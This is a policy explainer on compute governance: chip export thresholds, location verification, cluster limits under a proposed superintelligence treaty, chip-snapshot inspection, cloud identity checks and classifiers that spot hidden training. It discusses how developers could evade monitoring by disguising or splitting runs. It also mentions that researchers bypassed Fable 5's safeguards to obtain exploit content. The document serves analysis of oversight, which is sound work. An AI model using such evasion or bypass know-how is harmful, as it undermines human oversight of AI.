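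SB 27 gives safety research some protection. Developers could use new models for safety and security during the lag, and the state could require a minimum share of computing for safety. The amount of protection will depend on whether experiments that combine safety with other research count toward that minimum, the cap, or both.

Product improvements have less protection. Correcting a model's mistakes about drug doses requires further training, which would normally count as research. But the cap would leave plenty of room for routine corrections like this, because they need little computing. With 200,000 H100s at 40 per cent efficiency, a company can do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so even a large fine-tuning job of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy all of them for less than four hours. The cap would delay the next generation of models much more, as its supporters intend. If the company gave a tenth of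 its research computing to the final training run, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days under the cap, compared with 44 days without it.

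## How can rules on chips and clusters leave personal computers and small labs alone?

SB 27 would require someone to find out what each computing job inside a company is for. A rule on hardware avoids that, because it applies to whoever sells, exports or owns certain chips, whatever the chips are used for. But it risks covering personal computers too, because the graphics card in a gaming PC does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre AI chip. The rule therefore has to specify how the two differ.

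### What a data-centre chip has that a gaming card lacks

| | Nvidia H100 (data centre) | Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in 16-bit format | 989 trillion FLOP per second | 330 trillion FLOP per second |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Speed of links to other chips | 900 gigabytes per second | 64 gigabytes per second |
| Price | About $30,000 in 2025 | $1,599 at launch |
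| Data-centre use under Nvidia's software licence | Allowed | Not allowed |

The gaming card does arithmetic a third as fast as the data-center chip for about a twentieth of the price, so a company that needed only arithmetic speed would buy gaming cards. Frontier developers buy data-center chips instead, mainly because they have more memory and faster links to other chips.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill 14 H100s or 47 gaming cards. Groups of chips that work on different parts of the data also have to combine their corrections after every step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. In 16-bit format, the corrections take up 140 gigabytes. Sending them takes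 0.16 seconds at the H100's link speed, 2.2 seconds at the gaming card's, and about three hours over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second.

Running the finished model is much easier. If its owner compresses each parameter to 4 bits, the model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on two gaming cards. If each card handles half the network, the first card passes only about 16 kilobytes to the second for each token. The gap between training and running a model is similar at the frontier. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a cluster of only a few.

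A rule on data-centre chips can exempt gaming cards and still apply to almost all frontier training. It does much less to control who runs a model that anyone can download.

### How export controls treat gaming cards

American export controls already distinguish between the two kinds of chip. They use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

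TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The 2 is there because each step is two operations. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score about the same for chips that run twice as fast on numbers half as long.

A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Chips with somewhat lower scores fall into a less tightly controlled category. As of August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still uses TPP.

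Many gaming cards would meet the density test, but a note in the rule exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds to show the effect.

| Chip | TPP | Sold for data centres? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4080 | About 3,100 | No | Exempt, despite a density of about 8.2 |
| The same chip on a data-centre card | About 3,100 | Yes | Tightly controlled |
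| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | No | Exempt |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,300 | No | Controlled, but exceptions are available |
| H100 | 15,824 | Yes | Tightly controlled |

The RTX 4090 exceeds the limit on total processing performance by about 10 per cent, so the exemption for gaming cards doesn't apply. But an exporter may be able to use one of two standing exceptions instead of applying for a licence. Only one of them requires notice to the Commerce Department, under corrections that the Bureau of Industry and Security made in April 2024. Nvidia also produced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that falls just below the limit.

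The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so the student in the earlier examples can buy any of these gaming cards from an American shop without a licence, though a student in Shanghai may have to buy the slower card.

The marketing test is simple for buyers, but it depends on how the manufacturer presents a product as well as what the product can do. The 4,800 limit prevents a manufacturer from escaping the rule altogether by calling a very powerful chip a gaming card. Like any fixed threshold, though, it will cover more consumer products as they improve. Nvidia's next top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6,700. If cards in the RTX 4080's class doubled in speed every four years, they would reach 4,800 in about two and a half years.

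### Would the chip-security bills track gaming cards?

The first version of the Chip Security Act might have put tracking features into some gaming cards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on "any covered integrated circuit product" within 180 days. It defined these products by their export-control numbers, and PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* pointed out that the RTX 4090's number was among them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill's supporters replied that they had only meant data-centre GPUs.

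A later version of the bill fits that intention better. Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. This version excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". Unlike the export rule, it sets no performance limit on this exclusion, so even the RTX 4090 would be exempt. The Commerce Department would have to keep updating the definition so that it covered only data-centre products. The requirements wouldn't apply to any chip inside the United States.

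For chips it covers, the department could accept regular inspections, a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or "ping" location checks, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

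The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them.

Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a feature that confines a chip to an area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, since the department would keep its other powers under export law. The exclusion matters more to owners of gaming cards than this provision does.

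A small laboratory outside the United States could still be affected. For example, a university in Brazil that bought eight H100s might have to admit inspectors or keep the chips' location software running. That burden is modest. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) worries that such requirements are too light to stop smuggling, because owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection.

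The bill is close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that criticism of Nvidia's chief executive pushed lawmakers to back the package. If the final text keeps Huizenga's exclusion, it will not require trackers in consumer cards.

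### How many chips make a cluster worth watching?

A rule can also ignore chips that people own in small numbers and cover only large clusters. How large depends on what the rule is trying to catch. If C is the training compute of the smallest run that matters, s is the useful speed of one chip, and t is the longest that a developer would wait, the limit on unregistered chips should be about

N = C / (s × t)

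If each H100 runs at the earlier speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a developer would need about 7,900 of them to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about 790 for 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 79 for 10²⁴. A government that only wants to know who could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP within a year can therefore ignore a university with 100 H100s.

President Biden's 2023 order set its cluster limit far higher. As Ansari describes it, owners had to report clusters with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The order spared every small laboratory, but a cluster half that size could have done the same run in two months without its owner having to report it.

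At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 16. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI systems.

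### The student, the hospital and the startup under the agreement

The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect.

| Job | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
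| Student, one gaming card for a week | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Hospital, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Free |
| Startup, training a 7-billion-parameter model | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Frontier run | 10²⁶ | Banned |

The student and the hospital are both at less than 1/200 of the lower limit. The hospital could also keep its base model, although training a new one like it would be illegal.

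The startup, which none of the American laws covers, would face heavy requirements under the agreement. These start at training runs of 10²² FLOP, which cost about $14,000 in chip time. Before training, the startup's government would have to report the run to the agreement's technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The startup could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

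The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe. It could allow training runs for these purposes above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or presume approval for those in the middle band. The driving model described earlier, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, might therefore be allowed, but the startup's general-purpose model would have no obvious exception.

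### What would a university with 100 chips have to do?

Hardware limits would apply separately from these training bands. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would count as a covered cluster if the chips were in one place, had fast links between machines, or were networked to work together. Its owner would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s, running at half their top 8-bit speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

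A university with 100 H100s would be well over the limit. The duties formally fall on governments, which would pass them on roughly as follows:

- Within 120 days, the university would declare its cluster and register the type, number, location and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available. The register would need updating at least every 90 days.
- It might have to move the chips into a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Splitting them among departments to get under the limit would be forbidden.
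- Inspectors would check continuously how the university used the chips, perhaps with cameras, power measurements or repeats of jobs it had declared. If they couldn't rule out prohibited training, the chips would have to be switched off.
- Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and even broken ones would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

Researchers could still run jobs below 10²² FLOP without permission. But at the usual 40 per cent efficiency, all 100 chips would reach that figure in under three days, so a longer project on the whole cluster would need approval from both countries' inspectors.

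Scher and colleagues don't consider remote access overly onerous, since many people already rent chips that way. That seems right for a machine-learning group, but remote access would be a greater burden for a laboratory that connects its chips directly to a microscope or has promised patients to keep their data on site.

Very few individuals own 16 H100s, but 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards would just exceed the limit by processing speed. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and hardware that can be repurposed for AI, so a large gaming café could count as a covered cluster. This is plainly unintended, and the draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex. Copying the exclusion for chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres would protect the café, but it would also exempt a warehouse with 5,000 gaming cards. Excluding separate personal computers would be safer.

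### Limits on research

The research limits would apply however little compute the work used. The agreement would restrict research that significantly improved the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduced the compute it needs. It would also restrict research on training across scattered chips and on better AI chips. Some of this research would be prohibited, and some allowed under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

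Under the agreement, the student could train a small model on a gaming card, but might not be allowed to look for a much more efficient way to train general models on it. The agreement would permit the hospital's work because it exempts research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

Scher and colleagues hope their limits would do negligible damage outside AI, but expect them to be somewhat broad within it. Officials might interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, so monitoring "adjacent" research could affect many more people than the companies employ.

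### Why a stricter goal needs a lower limit

An agreement to prevent superintelligence needs a margin of safety because it could fail if a single hidden project succeeded, whereas a reporting law can miss a few models and still be useful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, but they want to monitor training at that scale, partly to detect improvements in training methods.

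Those improvements would also require lower limits. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three and a half years, it would be down to a single RTX 4090. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to sixtyfold, and at the fastest rate the limit would fall to a single RTX 4090 in less than a year.

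The research limits are meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and, like Shavit, think it would be wrong to try. Their agreement would protect gaming PCs by restricting what some scientists may study. If the research limits failed, the parties to the agreement would have to give up on its goal or break the promise to leave personal computers alone.

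Barnett, who also works at the institute, adds that if developers learned to train powerful models across many small clusters, each below the limit, governments would have to lower the limit or find other ways to detect such training. Either would be more intrusive. Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse once they exist, so Barnett wants governments to act early and expects the downsides of acting now to be relatively small.

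One of Barnett's recommendations would affect small laboratories before any agreement existed. Governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in places that are easy to track. The startup probably rents already, so it would notice little. But a hospital that wanted its own H100s to keep clinical notes in the building might not be able to buy them. Barnett would also have new AI chips work only if they confirm their location, which goes well beyond what Huizenga's text requires.

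### Is it worth the cost?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments accept strict controls on much smaller dangers. If they are right about the danger and their agreement would substantially reduce it, the burden on startups and universities is a minor objection. If 10,000 training runs a year needed approval, and paperwork and delay cost each one $50,000, the total would be $500 million, which is very little for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Acting early could also restrict fewer people, because a later agreement might need lower limits.

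The agreement has bigger drawbacks than paperwork. People would go without whatever new general-purpose models could have done for medicine, science and everyday work, perhaps for decades. Inspectors from two rival powers could veto a startup's product and see its code. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring could leak sensitive information and that governments could misuse it to control people, though they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Anyone who considers extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept these drawbacks. Even people who take the risk seriously could object that a secret state project might escape detection while universities and startups complied.

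The agreement, written in 2025, has become harder to defend. It lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research by themselves. By December 2026, California legislators were considering a waiting period for newer models because those models might be able to do so. Barnett warns that once dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor how people run them, even on small clusters. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the agreement would leave unregistered. A version written for today's models might therefore have to set its limit below 16 chips, which would affect more small laboratories that only want to run a model someone else has trained.

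## How can an inspector or cloud provider tell a frontier run from an everyday job?

A rule that exempts ordinary work can still burden everyone if officials have to inspect every chip to enforce it. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose comes close to this, since inspectors would continuously watch anyone with more than 16 H100s. Shavit's 2023 design, an early attempt at a lighter approach, leaves consumer devices alone and requires inspecting only a random sample of data-centre chips.

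### Matching chips to training records

In this design, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, briefly stops the chip at random moments and copies the model parameters held in its memory. In Shavit's examples, this happens about once every ten days. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short code that will no longer match the copy if anyone alters it, and stores the hash where the owner can't change it.

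The owner must also keep a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model. Anyone who repeated the training from this record would get almost exactly the parameters in the snapshot. Inventing a false record that leads to the same parameters should be very difficult, so the snapshot can identify the run that produced it.

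Inspectors then choose chips at random. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the stored hashes and ask for the matching training record. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they repeat only a few short stretches, on isolated computers that both sides trust. They learn whether the record is genuine and whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on FLOP, without seeing the data or the model.

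Governments would also track who owns each data-centre chip, from the factory onwards. Otherwise a developer could train on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Suppose a company owns N chips and uses m of them for a forbidden run, and an inspector checks s chips at random. If each of the m chips holds a snapshot from the run, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − s/N)ᵐ. To find at least one with probability p, the inspector has to check about

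s = N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/m))

The table shows the result for a company with 100,000 chips and a 99 per cent chance of detection.

| Chips used in the run | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 459 |
| 100 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 36,900 |
| 1 | 99,000 |

An inspector can find a run on 1,000 chips by checking fewer than one chip in 200, but finding a run on ten chips requires checking more than one in three.

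Shavit's own formula also takes into account how long a run lasts and how often chips save snapshots. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a run at least twice the size of the threshold within 30 days of its end, the owner of 100,000 H100s would have to show inspectors about 60 chips a year if the threshold were 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a threshold just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the number is 771, and with one the size of GPT-3's training run, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it is 24,300. The number is inversely proportional to the threshold, so a threshold the size of the startup's run would require about 91,000 inspections a year, or nearly one for every chip.

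Policing only large runs also takes far fewer inspectors. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could police runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips worldwide, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. Policing runs as small as the startup's would take about 27,000. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

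A short job may leave no trace. The hospital's fine-tuning took 29 chip-hours. If each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, there is an 89 per cent chance that no chip saved one during the job, in which case even inspecting every chip would not reveal it.

Shavit counts this weakness as a protection. A government could not use the system to stop people from training small models, which limits the harm an authoritarian government could do with it. This is more reassuring than a promise in a statute, because policing small runs would require a far larger inspectorate. But the protection depends on inspectors having to examine chips physically, either on site or by having them sent in. Shavit would prefer chips to report their logs remotely, and proposes physical inspection because a well-resourced owner could tamper with the chips. A government that trusted remote reports could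 check every chip without a large inspectorate, and could order more frequent snapshots to catch shorter jobs.

### What the design asks of ordinary users

Small jobs escape detection, but owners of monitored chips still have to keep a training record for any run an inspector might ask about. A snapshot from one chip may contain only part of a model, so an inspector can't tell from it whether the run was large or small. The hospital's record would include its patients' clinical notes, which the hospital would have to store until the inspectors no longer needed them. The hash hides the notes from the inspectors, but a thief who broke into the hospital's storage could still read them.

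Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for teaching and small-scale research. One idea is to restrict the connections between those chips so that nobody could use them for a large run, but inspectors would need a way to confirm how the owner had connected them. Shavit also expects much more resistance if saving snapshots and storing records adds 20 per cent to the cost of training than if it adds 1 per cent.

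The design has other stated limits. Owners had already bought hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Nobody has a proven, efficient method for detecting a false training record. Data-centre chips also do work such as climate modelling, which produces no model parameters to save. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to recognise such work, so some chips would have to go without the logging firmware, and the system could verify only how the others were used.

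Three years later, the most ambitious parts are still not ready. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware rates on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Two simpler methods are available now, at least where cloud companies cooperate: reading their billing records and classifying jobs by how they use the hardware. Ansari expects identity checks on large customers to be possible soon.

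### Start with the bill

A cloud company can rule out nearly all its customers without looking at their work. Even if H100s ran at top speed in the faster 8-bit format, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at $2 an hour. Most developers would need far more chip-hours, because chips don't run at top speed in practice.

The hospital bought 29 chip-hours and the startup about 58,000, so neither could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever they were doing. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached certain fractions of a legal threshold. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and they would not need to see the customer's code or data.

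A customer's cloud bill doesn't cover chips that the customer owns or rents from other providers. The provider also can't use the bill to tell a frontier developer from a company that uses just as many chips to run a popular chatbot or simulate the weather. To tell these few customers apart, the provider needs to know who they are or what their chips are doing.

### Identity checks and reports

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, modelled on the checks banks make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, however small the rental. Providers told the department that they usually asked customers for an email address and a payment method, but had no standard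 set of information about them.

The proposal would also have required a provider to report when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would have decided which models qualified. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included being aware that such training was highly probable and deliberately looking away. A provider therefore wouldn't have had to read its customers' code, but it couldn't have ignored obvious signs of such training.

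A hospital in Canada that rented eight chips for an afternoon would have had to prove its identity, even though its job was hundreds of thousands of times too small to matter. American customers were formally exempt, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* predicted that ordinary cloud users would feel the effects later than providers but would still face more extensive reporting requirements.

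A second proposal, in September 2024, was much narrower. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) shows that it kept the thresholds of Biden's order for models and clusters, but raised the minimum speed of a cluster's links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. According to the Federal Register (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on their training plans for the next six months, their security and their safety tests. Cluster owners would have reported each cluster's location and computing power, but not their customers' jobs. The department would have kept the reports confidential. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed, a small burden for a company that could afford such a run.

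President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the department had finalized either proposal. The revocation removed the mandate for reports on training runs. It left the legal basis for the identity checks in place because they rested on a separate order that Trump had issued in January 2021.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest American rule applies to data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not treated renting out computing capacity as an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

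Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one data centre or several linked ones. An H100 scores 15,824 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the usual 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

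This threshold exempts small cloud companies abroad. A company with 500 H100s can't exceed it even if all its customers are Chinese, unless its data centre is linked to others. A larger company has to find out where its customers are headquartered and who owns them, directly or indirectly, but it doesn't have to look at the jobs they run.

But the threshold seems to apply to Chinese customers' combined use, so it may not protect small customers. If 95 Chinese startups each rented eight H100s at the same data centre, together they would exceed the threshold, although none could train a frontier model. The operator might turn some of them away to avoid needing a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule adds up computing power, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

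The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts the use of chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. This spares some very large ordinary jobs, but to rely on the exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is doing. A company could train a language model on chips it had rented for recommendations. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

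Another part of the rule has no exemption for ordinary work. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company or is owned by one. A university in Brazil that orders eight H100s may have to wait for US approval, even if it only wants to study crop diseases.

| Measure | Whose identity or activity gets checked | Size | What the provider or inspector sees | Status in December 2026 |
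|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's design | Owners of data-centre chips | Inspections aimed at large runs, records for small ones too | Serial numbers, hashes, whether the run followed the rules | Proposal |
| Cloud identity rule, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds | No minimum for identity checks | Identity, and signs of large training runs | Not adopted before the 2025 revocation |
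| Reporting rule, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ FLOP, or clusters of about 100,000 H100s | Nothing about ordinary customers | Not adopted before the 2025 revocation |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres' customers, to find those tied to China and other embargoed countries | About 760 H100s | Headquarters, ownership, amount of computing; purpose if the exemption applies | In force |

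### Can a provider recognise training?

Identity checks don't reveal whether a large customer is training a model or running one. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) listed how to tell the two apart as an unsolved question. They wanted an answer so that rules could exclude the great majority of computers, which have nothing to do with industrial-scale AI.

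Training and inference should differ in how they use power, because only training involves a backward pass and an update to the parameters. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops. This drop repeats over thousands of training steps, creating a regular pattern that inference lacks.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes classifiers that used technical data about the machines to distinguish AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, after training on more than 3,000 computing jobs at MIT. Cloud companies could also ask customers what they plan to run and compare the answers with the hardware data.

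*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a broader test of 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers read nine measurements that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed 1.1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. These figures include many runs that the researchers had disguised. On undisguised jobs, a classifier that had learned from all nine types of chip made no mistakes, though its accuracy fell to 97.6 per cent for kinds of job it had never seen.

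An inspector might not trust readings from a chip that the customer or operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured power from outside, with a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. In April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, a gap these two studies partly fill. Both found that some disguises are harder to detect, so the methods work better on cooperative customers than on determined cheats.

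Neither study tested anything close to a frontier run. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight, all in one machine. The classifiers also don't estimate a run's size, so the student's model, the hospital's fine-tuning and a frontier model all count as training.

### Why the order of the checks matters

Suppose a cloud company handles 100,000 jobs a month, including 20,000 training jobs, of which only two are large enough for a law to cover. If the company ran Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on every job, it would correctly flag about 19,800 training jobs and mistakenly flag about 2,400 other jobs. Someone would then have to review more than 22,000 jobs, nearly all from people doing ordinary work, to find the two that the law covers.

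If the company looked at bills first, it might find ten customers with enough chip-hours to matter, and the same classifier would never examine the hospital or the startup. Suppose two of the ten are training very large models and the other eight run chatbots or simulations. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier would wrongly flag one of those eight about once every four months, and the company could clear that up with a phone call.

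The classifier's mistakes may not be random, however. A company whose legitimate simulation looks like training could get flagged every month. It would need a simple way to appeal, such as showing its code to an auditor once.

### Privacy

Rahman and Tajdari's method never accesses a customer's code, data or model, so they call it privacy-preserving, but physical measurements can reveal more than their collector intends. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical traces to work out parts of a model and even reconstruct users' text. Readings once a second probably reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million samples a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting the sampling rate by a factor of 256 hardly hurt their results, so an inspector could collect far less data, and should delete it quickly.

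Identity checks also create a file on each customer, which thieves could steal and governments could demand. Several commenters on the 2024 proposal worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that such laws either didn't protect the information or allowed exceptions for it. That may settle the legal question, but it doesn't make the files safer. Some large cloud companies also develop AI, and would learn when a competing customer had started a large training run.

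Supporters can answer that providers already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. This is a good answer for checks based on billing, but a weaker one for passports and ownership records, which providers often don't have. The simplest protection is to require these documents only from large customers. If identity checks started at 100,000 H100-hours, worth about $200,000, the hospital and the startup would be exempt, and a customer would still have to identify itself long before it reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

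### Small cloud companies

The cost of setting up identity checks depends only partly on how many customers a company has. If the software, training and legal advice cost $300,000 a year, they would use up 10 per cent of revenue at a cloud company that earns $3 million and 0.001 per cent at one that earns $30 billion. Commenters told the department in 2021 that the costs would be substantial. Some warned that related powers to cut off foreign customers would drive business to clouds outside the United States.

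In response, the department would have let the checks vary with a provider's size, complexity and risk, and exempted providers that followed good security practices. But a provider would have had to apply for the exemption in writing and show that its security programme was good enough. A large company has staff for that, but a small one might find applying as much work as the checks themselves. A threshold on computing capacity, like the one in the November 2026 rule, is easier for small providers because they only have to count their chips.

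Any minimum size gives customers a reason to stay below it. With a minimum of 100,000 chip-hours, a developer would need at least 14 accounts to reach 10²⁵ FLOP anonymously. If all the accounts were with one provider, it could notice that they shared a bank card or exchanged data. If each were with a different provider, the providers would have to compare records to notice. Sharing records on every customer would undo much of the privacy the minimum was meant to protect. For now, providers have little need to do this, because a developer who split a large run among 14 of them would lose the fast connections between chips that make such a run practical.

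## Which costs reach consumers even when only developers are regulated?

Students, hospitals and startups that are exempt from a law still use the regulated companies' products. If a developer has to delay a model, withdraw it or make it refuse more requests, its customers are affected too. This happened twice in the United States in June 2026.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

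Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone, including Americans whom the rule allowed to keep their access, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company with every customer's passport on file could have kept the Americans connected. Identity checks can therefore benefit users even though they reduce their privacy, at least under a rule that depends on nationality.

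The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but if the finding is right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

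| Who was affected | What they went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own services | The model | 19 days |
| Users of Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds | The model | Somewhat longer |
| Approved American users of Mythos 5 | The model | At least 14 days |
| Everyone outside OpenAI's approved group | GPT-5.6, which they had not yet had | 13 days |

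Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again on June 26, but that its letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. The public therefore waited longer for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, than these specialists did for Mythos 5.

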